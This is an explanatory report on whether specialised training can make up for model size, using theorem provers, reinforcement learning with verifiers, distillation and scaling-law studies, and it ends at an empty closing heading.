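# Whether task-specific training can substitute for model scale

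## What is being compared when a small specialised model beats a large general one?

In mid-2025 a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to write mathematical proofs, solved 84.6% of the problems in a standard test on which a 671-billion-parameter model had solved 82.4%. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) presented the small model as outperforming one 80 times its size. Researchers have reported similar results for text classification and logic puzzles, and have tried the same approach on persuasion and forecasting. In each case they train a small model intensively on one task and compare it with a much larger model. If task-specific training can substitute for model scale, some capabilities that seem to require a very large model are within reach of anyone able to train a small one.

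### Parameters, training and compute

A language model is a neural network that extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers, set by training, that determine how likely each possible next token is, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, such as a set of worked proofs. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

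A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, and people use it without further training on the task at hand. A specialised model is trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Many specialised language models start as general-purpose ones, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Lin and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including about 5 trillion in a stage weighted towards science, coding and reasoning.

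Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes twice as much compute according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), or another 4 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies checking whether their models cross the compute thresholds associated with the EU's AI Act. In one of the worked examples, training a model with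 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time someone uses the trained model. Only the forward pass remains, so

compute per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

and the total grows with the length of the answer and the number of attempts. Both rules leave out some costs, chiefly the extra work of relating each token to a long preceding text.

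### The 8-billion and the 671-billion prover

The larger prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, has fewer active parameters than total parameters because it is a mixture of experts. It shares this architecture with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of its layers contain 256 parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small routing component selects 8 of them, and one further block processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active for any one token. Experts that aren't selected require no arithmetic for that token, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, uses the active count rather than the total in the compute formula. Qwen3-8B is a dense model, so all its parameters are active for every token.

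For the two provers the rules give the following figures.

| | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Ratio, larger model to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 671 billion | 84 |
| Active parameters per token | 8 billion | 37 billion | 4.6 |
| Compute per generated token | 16 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP | 4.6 |
| Pretraining tokens | 36 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 0.4 |
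| Pretraining compute | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 |

The large model has 84 times as many parameters as the small one, but it does less than five times as much arithmetic per token. Its pretraining took only about twice as much compute, because Alibaba trained the small, 8-billion-parameter model on well over twice as much text. Lin and colleagues began specialising the small model after this general pretraining, so their specialised training did not replace it.

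The figure of 84 does describe the difference in memory. All 671 billion parameters have to be kept in memory because the router may pick any of them. In DeepSeek's own service, the smallest unit for generating text spans 320 GPUs, the processors on which such models run. DeepSeek chose that arrangement to serve many users quickly, and smaller installations are possible, but an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a single consumer machine. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025 that included most models below 10 billion parameters.

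Lin and colleagues compared the two provers on MiniF2F, a set of 244 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean thus acts as a verifier, a program that automatically decides whether an answer is correct. Verifiers are useful in training. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, for example, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave their model a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted and 0 for each it rejected. Verifiers also make repeated attempts worthwhile, because they can pick out one correct proof among many failures. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and the score depends heavily on k. The 671B prover solves 61.9% of MiniF2F with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Lin and colleagues compared the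 models at 32 attempts each, and theirs was still ahead at 8,192, with 90.2%.

The lead is small: 2.2 percentage points on 244 problems, or about five problems. It is probably real on these problems, since each score has a margin of 0.6 points either way.

Models given the same number of attempts don't necessarily use the same amount of compute, either. The 671B prover writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt on this test, or 5.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. Lin and colleagues allowed their smaller model up to 30,000 tokens, and an attempt of that length would take 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The small model therefore needs a little over a fifth of the compute if its attempts are as long as the large model's, but nearly the same amount if they reach the token limit.

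The larger model is also a specialist. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3's pretrained base on formal proofs, then applied reinforcement learning, using Lean to check the proofs. The smaller model learned in part from the larger one. Lin and colleagues produced their first set of training proofs with the 7B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and used the 671B version again to generate examples of how to repair a failed proof. Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, usually called distillation, makes it harder to decide how much compute to attribute to the smaller model. Under the European Commission's rules for cumulative training compute, a developer need not count the compute used to train the parent model, but must count the compute used to generate private training data, including attempts it later discards. An 8B prover trained this way takes little compute partly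 because someone else has already trained a 671B one.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that specialised training substitutes for size can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that a small specialised model matches a large general model's score on one test. The MiniF2F result supports this, though the test no longer separates strong provers well. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) ran four specialised provers of between 4 and 32 billion parameters and found that all four solved the same 83.2% of the problems. *Goedel-Architect* (2026), which runs the open-weight general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash inside a harness (software that supplies a model with tools, retries and checks), reached 99.2%. When every model can solve most of the problems, a tie or a narrow win depends on a few dozen hard ones.

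A stronger claim is that the small model matches the large one across a whole family of tasks, here proving formal theorems in general. The same 8B prover shows that a small model can win on one test and clearly lose on another. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Spark-Prover-X1* that it solved 25 problems on PutnamBench, a set of some 650 problems from a North American undergraduate competition, while the 671B model solved 22, both with 32 attempts. On ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as topology and abstract algebra, they report that the 8B prover solved 19.4%. Ren and colleagues measured 30.5% there for the 671B model, again with 32 attempts. The two papers probably allowed the same number of attempts on ProofNet, since they agree on the score of DeepSeek's 7B prover. If so, the small model is three problems ahead on PutnamBench and about twenty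 behind on ProofNet's 186 problems.

The scores drop sharply on problems further from competition mathematics. *FATE* is a set of abstract and commutative algebra problems at three levels of difficulty. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), popular open-source provers solve around 50% of the easiest level, 3% of the next and none of the hardest.

In the remaining sense, the comparison measures how much model size a given amount of specialised training is worth. If a model with N parameters reaches some score after specialised training, and a model without that training needs M parameters to match it, the training was worth a factor of M/N at that score. A developer with a fixed budget would most like to know this factor, but a single pair of models is not enough to measure it. DeepSeek's 7B prover, for instance, scores 75.6% on MiniF2F at 32 attempts, nine points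 below the 8B model of Lin and colleagues and about seven below DeepSeek's own 671B. These scores suggest that a better way of training a small prover was worth more than a 96-fold increase in parameters, but the two small provers started from different base models, so some of the nine points may come from Alibaba's pretraining rather than from training on proofs.

Comparisons within one training recipe are cleaner. Lin and colleagues put a 32B model through the same stages as their 8B model, and it scored 88.1%, 3.5 points more than the 8B model. Size still helped after specialised training, so the two seem at least partly complementary. To measure how much specialised training can make up for a given difference in size, researchers have to vary both while keeping the base models, the data and the number of attempts comparable.

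Most of the published evidence consists of scores on single tests, but writers often cite it to support broader claims. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* contends that small models are powerful enough for most of the work inside AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. Part of its evidence is that xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 at calling tools correctly. Since that result covers only one skill, the case for replacing large models also depends on the paper's argument that detailed prompts and fixed output formats confine an agent's model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should suffice. The paper also presents the opposing view that a large model of the same generation will always do better, even on a single task, because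 it understands language more broadly. Which view is right in a given case depends largely on whether the inputs stay within what the small model was trained to handle.

### What makes a domain narrow

A domain is narrow to the extent that it has a stable input distribution, a single scoring rule and little need for outside knowledge. These are properties of the task and don't depend on a model's size or training compute. Similarly, under European regulators' guidelines, a model for transcription, weather forecasting or gaming can exceed the threshold of 10²³ FLOP and still not count as general-purpose if it lacks capabilities across a broad range of tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

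An input distribution is stable when the problems a model meets in use resemble those it met in training. In formal proof, the distribution is less stable than one might expect. *LAMP* (2026) notes that developers train specialised provers mostly on competition problems and fixed snapshots of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. When Mathlib's maintainers rename or retire a lemma, a prover that relies on the old name can fail, even though the mathematics has not changed.

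When one scoring rule defines a good answer for every input, each round of training pushes the model in the same direction. One of the clearest examples is scoring a proof by whether Lean accepts it. An assistant that has to be accurate, brief and tactful is judged by several standards, and training that improves it on one may make it worse on another.

Outside knowledge matters because a model stores facts in its parameters, and a small model has fewer parameters. A high-school competition problem may require a lot of ingenuity, but it draws on a fairly short list of theorems, while a topology exercise assumes the definitions and standard results of the subject. This difference is one plausible reason the 8B prover edged ahead of the 671B on MiniF2F but fell well behind it on ProofNet.

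## How does repeated training on one objective improve a small model?

A model that specialises in one task can generate much of its own training data by attempting the same problems repeatedly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The model went through the set about 20 times, making eight attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of about 1.2 million attempts. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a verifier scores the attempts.

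### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. It draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. Where no verifier exists, developers can use a reward model, which predicts how good an attempt is.
3. The training program either keeps the successful attempts and discards the rest, or gives every attempt a weight that depends on its score.
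4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce the attempts it kept or weighted positively.

The next round starts from the updated model, often with harder problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sample up to 256 attempts per problem, sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took, and shift training towards the harder ones as the model improves. Developers can also run repeated rounds of training on the single problem they want solved, which is one form of test-time training.

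Expert iteration is the simplest version of the loop. The developer fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts, as if they were human-written examples, and repeats. STaR (2022) was an early version for language models and, according to *SmolTulu* (2024), pioneered self-taught reasoning in mathematics. Reinforcement learning with a verifier also trains on the failed attempts, making them less likely. It usually updates the model after every batch, so the attempts come from a nearly current version.

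In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself, or writes problems and then solves them, so the difficulty rises as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without training on human games.

Distillation takes the attempts from a larger model, so the small model doesn't have to solve anything itself first. Lin and colleagues did this with proofs from the 671B prover. In an early example, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's code-davinci-002 write 40 solutions to each of 7,000 school arithmetic problems. They kept the roughly 130,000 solutions that reached the right answer and trained much smaller models on them. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the small model writes the attempts and the larger one guides it token by token.

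Many developers distil first and then use reinforcement learning. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) did this in *ZeroHero* with agents of 5 to 50 million parameters that had no general pretraining. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, agents trained to imitate a 27-billion-parameter model reached at most 8.7 achievements per game. Reinforcement learning then raised a 5-million-parameter agent's score to 14.3, above its teacher's 12, although the 14.3 comes from training games rather than a separate test. In a simulated shop, the trained agent completed 67% of tasks, slightly below its teacher's 70%.

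### From scores to updates

A common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

An attempt's advantage is its weight in the update. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

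- Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, and the advantages of all eight add up to zero. Correct attempts count for more when they are rare: a single correct attempt out of eight would have an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven correct attempts would have only +0.38.

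If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A problem therefore contributes to training only while the model solves it in some attempts but not others, so developers have to replace the problems as the model improves. In the training run by Chen and colleagues, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

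### The cold-start limit

At the other end are problems that the model almost never solves. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing about the problem from more than 99 in 100 groups of eight attempts. Eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a success when the rate is 10%, but the developer would need about 840 attempts to have the same chance at 0.1%. According to *POPE* (2026), larger batches and longer training don't help when the success rate is close to zero.

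Whether a model has any first successes to learn from depends largely on the base model, meaning the model before this training. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems from atmospheric science in which a familiar formula no longer applies, for example because a linear approximation fails when carbon dioxide doubles. They then trained two open-weight models with reinforcement learning. The two base models never found the right answer in a combined 19 cases, and training taught them only 3 of these. The older model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 14 of the 19, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B for 5. The two are almost the same size, so most of that difference probably comes from pretraining.

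Model size matters too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two base models of the same generation on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 10% on the first attempt, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 20%.

Training can improve a small model substantially if the model is already capable enough. On 46 problems of the same kind that Ran and colleagues held out of training, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 34.8% to 54.9%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 2.2% to only 16.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and received no special training, solved 56.5%. With so few problems, the true difference between DeepSeek and the trained Qwen3.5-9B could be more than ten points. Their scores were also close only when DeepSeek's extended reasoning was switched off. Every frontier model tested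 with reasoning on solved at least 97%.

One way around the cold start is to add easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Several more elaborate methods failed, including giving partial credit for intermediate progress, but mixing in easier versions of the task worked without any change to the training algorithm.

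In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward didn't teach it the behaviour, but giving credit for partial matches raised the rate to nearly 50%. Partial credit probably helps only if the steps it rewards lead towards a full solution.

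The other option is to show the model solutions. When Ran and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points. On-policy distillation from a teacher that had the correct formula raised accuracy from 0% to 71%.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Training may not add abilities at all if it mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using many attempts per problem. They reasoned that pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at a large k shows which problems it can solve at all. A model that has gained abilities should therefore stay ahead of the original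 as k grows.

In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Base models could also solve almost every AIME problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but lose some of the rarer ones. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed above its base model at every number of attempts, so it seemed to have learned something new from its teacher.

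The later results from Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. These are percentages of the 120 AIME problems solved:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

With up to 64 attempts, the trained 4B model does about as well as the 8B base model, so reinforcement learning made up for roughly a twofold difference in size here. At 256 attempts, the 8B base model is 7 points ahead. How well training substitutes for size therefore depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether there is a way to identify the correct one.

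Critics first questioned pass@k itself, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces a stricter version that also requires the reasoning to be correct, and by that measure the trained models do better at every k. Lucky guesses can't fully explain the crossover, though, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. They also read the solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found that, for most of the problems the base model had solved, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning.

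Other researchers looked for tasks on which the base model fails completely. In May 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues wrote in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that this expansion appeared on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model had done poorly.

Sun and colleagues then ran a cleaner test. They invented a programming language based on an old Flash game, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining, and chose a family of problems that a 4B model failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start didn't work, so they first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole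 family. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images went from no successes in 512 attempts to a success rate of about 10% on mazes with two turns, though it still struggled with much longer ones.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yue and colleagues. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve, but it also describes the opposing view that this happens only in domains the base model had already learned well. Competition mathematics is such a domain, but an invented programming language isn't.

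An average can also hide new abilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. When they followed the problems that their base model had failed 256 times, some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

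They then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. Their algorithm gives wrong attempts a fixed negative reward, so even a group of eight failures affects training. Pass@256 rose from 53% to 63% on AIME 2025, but that is only three of 30 problems. On three larger tests, pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's, so the method mostly prevented losses.

The timing of the gains and losses is still unclear. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that abilities may narrow early in training and expand later, but Chen and colleagues saw most of the gains early and growing losses afterwards.

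Studies of what changes inside the model mostly suggest that training makes it more reliable. Zhang and colleagues let the 4B base model write solutions and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. They caution that this doesn't settle whether training creates new lines of reasoning, since one changed token can redirect everything after it. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1B model through training and found no change in how its internal activity reflected arithmetic errors. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128.

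Findings also conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that it can. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five sub-problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without them it made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on individual mathematical skills that mostly didn't carry over to problems needing two of them. Training directly on combinations works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model trained on two-part problems scored 69% on three-part ones, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems.

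As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable when the reward is simply right or wrong and pretraining has already covered the subject. It can add abilities when the model has help reaching its first successes, such as partial credit, easier problems or a teacher. Across five base models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When a stronger model also supplied solutions to about 20 carefully chosen problems per round, the average rose 9.8 points above that of the base models. A small specialist can therefore go beyond its base model, but often with help from a larger one.

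### The loss of general ability

Training a model on one objective can damage abilities the objective doesn't measure. Fu and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Flan-T5, a family of Google models. The trained models did better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied and difficult tasks.

| Parameters | GSM8K, before → after (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, before → after (%) |
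|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 |

The specialised 760-million-parameter model outscored both the unspecialised 11-billion-parameter model and LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that scored 14.8%, at arithmetic, but it lost most of its ability on the other tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard scores are for direct answers. When Fu and colleagues prompted the specialised models to reason step by step on those tasks, all four scored close to zero. The largest model kept the most general ability, which fits Fu and colleagues' proposed explanation that a small model has limited capacity and specialisation moves it from general tasks to the target.

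Newer studies find smaller losses in other abilities, at least with reinforcement learning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning kept these abilities more reliably than models fine-tuned on example solutions. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to write, while distillation trains it to imitate a different model.

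In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on sequences of reasoning tasks. Later training lowered performance on earlier tasks by only 2.5 percentage points on average. But the final models reached just 88% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks together, mainly because they had initially learned each task less well. Adding problems from earlier tasks to later training, with new attempts by the current model, closed the gap. All the tasks were reasoning puzzles, so the small loss is weak evidence that models would also retain factual knowledge or conversational ability.

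A specialist model can also fail at its own task when the problems change. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7B model to work backwards from a short program's output to inputs that would produce it. The model scored about 90% on new programs like those in its training, but 6% on programs whose output differed in length from the input. It usually derived the answer step by step on the familiar problems, but on the unfamiliar ones it often tried every combination until it ran out of space. When half of the training problems had a single answer that the model could derive with certainty, it derived answers nearly twice as often on the unfamiliar problems and solved many more of them.

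## How much model size is specialised training worth?

The trade between specialised training and model size can be described as an exchange rate, such as how much extra training data or compute a model needs to match the score of one ten times its size. Researchers estimate these rates by training models of many sizes on varying amounts of data, then fitting a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results.

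### Trading parameters for fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made an early estimate of this kind of rate. They trained some language models on Python code alone, and pretrained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. The pretrained models needed much less Python to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The effective data transferred, as they call it, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed without pretraining. In one example, they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, and the effective data transferred was roughly 1,000 times that amount.

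The results fit a simple formula:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)⁰·¹⁸ × (parameters)⁰·³⁸

Here k is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the data transferred by 10⁰·³⁸, or about 2.4. A developer would need about 130 times as much fine-tuning data to get the same increase without a larger model, since 0.38 is slightly more than twice 0.18. Hernandez and colleagues round this to a hundredfold. Making up for an 84-fold gap in size, like the one between the two provers, would take more than 10,000 times as much fine-tuning data.

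The formula only holds when fine-tuning data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the data needed to bring a model of a given size within about 1% of its best possible loss. A small model given 10,000 times as much data would often exceed that limit. Beyond it, pretraining can do harm. When Python data were plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining on English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave the parameters less able to adapt.

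The rate also depends on the pretraining data. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, the exponent for fine-tuning data fell from 0.18 to 0.096, while the exponent for size stayed at 0.38. More Python added less because pretraining had already covered much of the same material. All of these figures describe how well a model predicts Python text. Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure whether the code the models wrote worked, and they caution that the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

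More general pretraining can't always replace specialist data, either. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

loss = (A × p⁻ᵃ + G) × f⁻ᵇ + E

In this formula, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no training can remove. As pretraining grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, leaving the constant G, which is the transfer gap between the pretraining text and the target task. When G is large, only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss much further.

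### Does specialising pay less as models grow?

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) found that specialising mattered more as models grew. They had expected it to matter less, because a large model might have room for both general and specialist knowledge.

The experiment started from four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on Portuguese web pages. One copy of each model was trained on a single pass through about 58 billion tokens of unfiltered pages. Three more copies were specialised, one each in law, medicine and accounting, by training on about seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of selected pages. Copies of the same size therefore had the same compute budget, which by the usual formula was about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest models and 5 × 10²¹ for the largest.

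The tests were Brazilian professional exams: the bar exam, an exam for doctors who trained abroad, and an accountancy exam. Malaquias Junior and colleagues scored each answer by its perplexity, which here is 1 divided by the probability the model gives to the correct option. A model that is certain of the correct option scores 1, and one that guesses blindly among four options scores 4.

Specialised models beat general ones at every size on all three exams. Perplexity followed a power law in the number of parameters:

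perplexity = (parameters ÷ constant)⁻ᵃ

Two of the fits for the medical and accountancy exams have exponents of 0.12 and 0.16, so doubling model size lowers perplexity by roughly 8 to 11%. In law, the gap between specialised and general models showed no clear trend with size. In medicine and accountancy, the gap seemed to widen as models grew, although the web collection had few pages on these subjects, so the filter let through many that were only loosely related.

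Specialising also saved more compute in larger models. On the bar exam, the general 1.5B model needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach its best score as the specialised one needed to reach its own. At 14B the ratio was 4.3. The ratio rose almost entirely because of the specialised models, which reached their best score after 33.6 billion tokens at 1.5B and 12.6 billion at 14B, while the general models needed about 54 billion at both sizes. Larger models may learn faster from specialist text. They may also overfit sooner, since 12.6 billion tokens is only one and a half passes through the legal pages.

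Malaquias Junior and colleagues checked whether their filter had just picked better-written pages by testing the models on Portuguese exams in other subjects. The general models did better on those exams, so the gains in law, medicine and accountancy came from specialising. But each curve is based on four models, the largest about nine times the size of the smallest. The results are good evidence that specialising keeps its value up to 14 billion parameters, but they tell us little about frontier models.

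### When specialist data are scarce

Many developers have far less than 8.4 billion tokens of specialist text. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, compared models of 126 million and 771 million parameters using as little as 1 million tokens of such text, about ten books' worth. It averaged the results over nine kinds of text, including legal documents, parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles. The figures below are for perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

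| | No specialist data | 1 million tokens | 8 million tokens | 64 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M, no pretraining | – | 227.1 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
| 126M, pretrained | 33.0 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| 771M, pretrained | 28.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

With 1 million specialist tokens, or ten books, the small model easily beats a large model that has had none, so the books make up for a sixfold difference in size. If the large model gets the same ten books, interpolation between the columns suggests that the small model needs between 5 and 11 times as much specialist data to catch up. The Python exponents imply about 45 times as much for the same gap in size, though the two studies measure slightly different things.

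Grangier and colleagues also found a better way to train the small model. They sorted the general pretraining text into 1,024 clusters by topic and style, and sampled most heavily from the clusters that were common in the specialist data. After fine-tuning on 1 million specialist tokens, the small model beat the large one and took at most 130 GPU-hours to train, compared with 650. With 8 or 64 million specialist tokens, the large model won. The large model had only ordinary pretraining, so the small model's win at 1 million tokens reflects a better training method as well as specialisation.

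The method requires new pretraining for every domain, so the compute it needs rises with the number of domains. For a developer who needs many specialised models, Grangier and colleagues recommend training one 1.4-billion-parameter network from which small models can be derived with little compute. Distilling the large model into the small one worked less well for the same total compute, because the large model needed pretraining too.

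With much more specialist data, a small model can make up for a larger difference in size. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Meta's Code Llama 7B, which was trained on an extra 500 billion tokens of code and matched the general-purpose Llama 2 70B on programming tests. By the usual formula for training compute, the extra training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used to pretrain the 70B model. The tenfold difference in size is probably due partly to the choice of comparison model, since Meta had trained Llama 2 on general text.

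The trade-off between specialised training and model size can differ even between closely related tasks. In dense retrieval, a model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) estimates that, for a given amount of fine-tuning compute, increasing model size helps 1.46 times as much as adding specialist data. In reranking, a model reads the query alongside each candidate document and puts the candidates in order. For this task, *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) favours using more of any extra compute for data than for model size.

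A developer with a new task probably has to measure the rate. To do this with little compute, Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one model on 1% and 10% of the available data, then fine-tuning models of different sizes on all of it, and comparing the losses.

### What size provides that training doesn't

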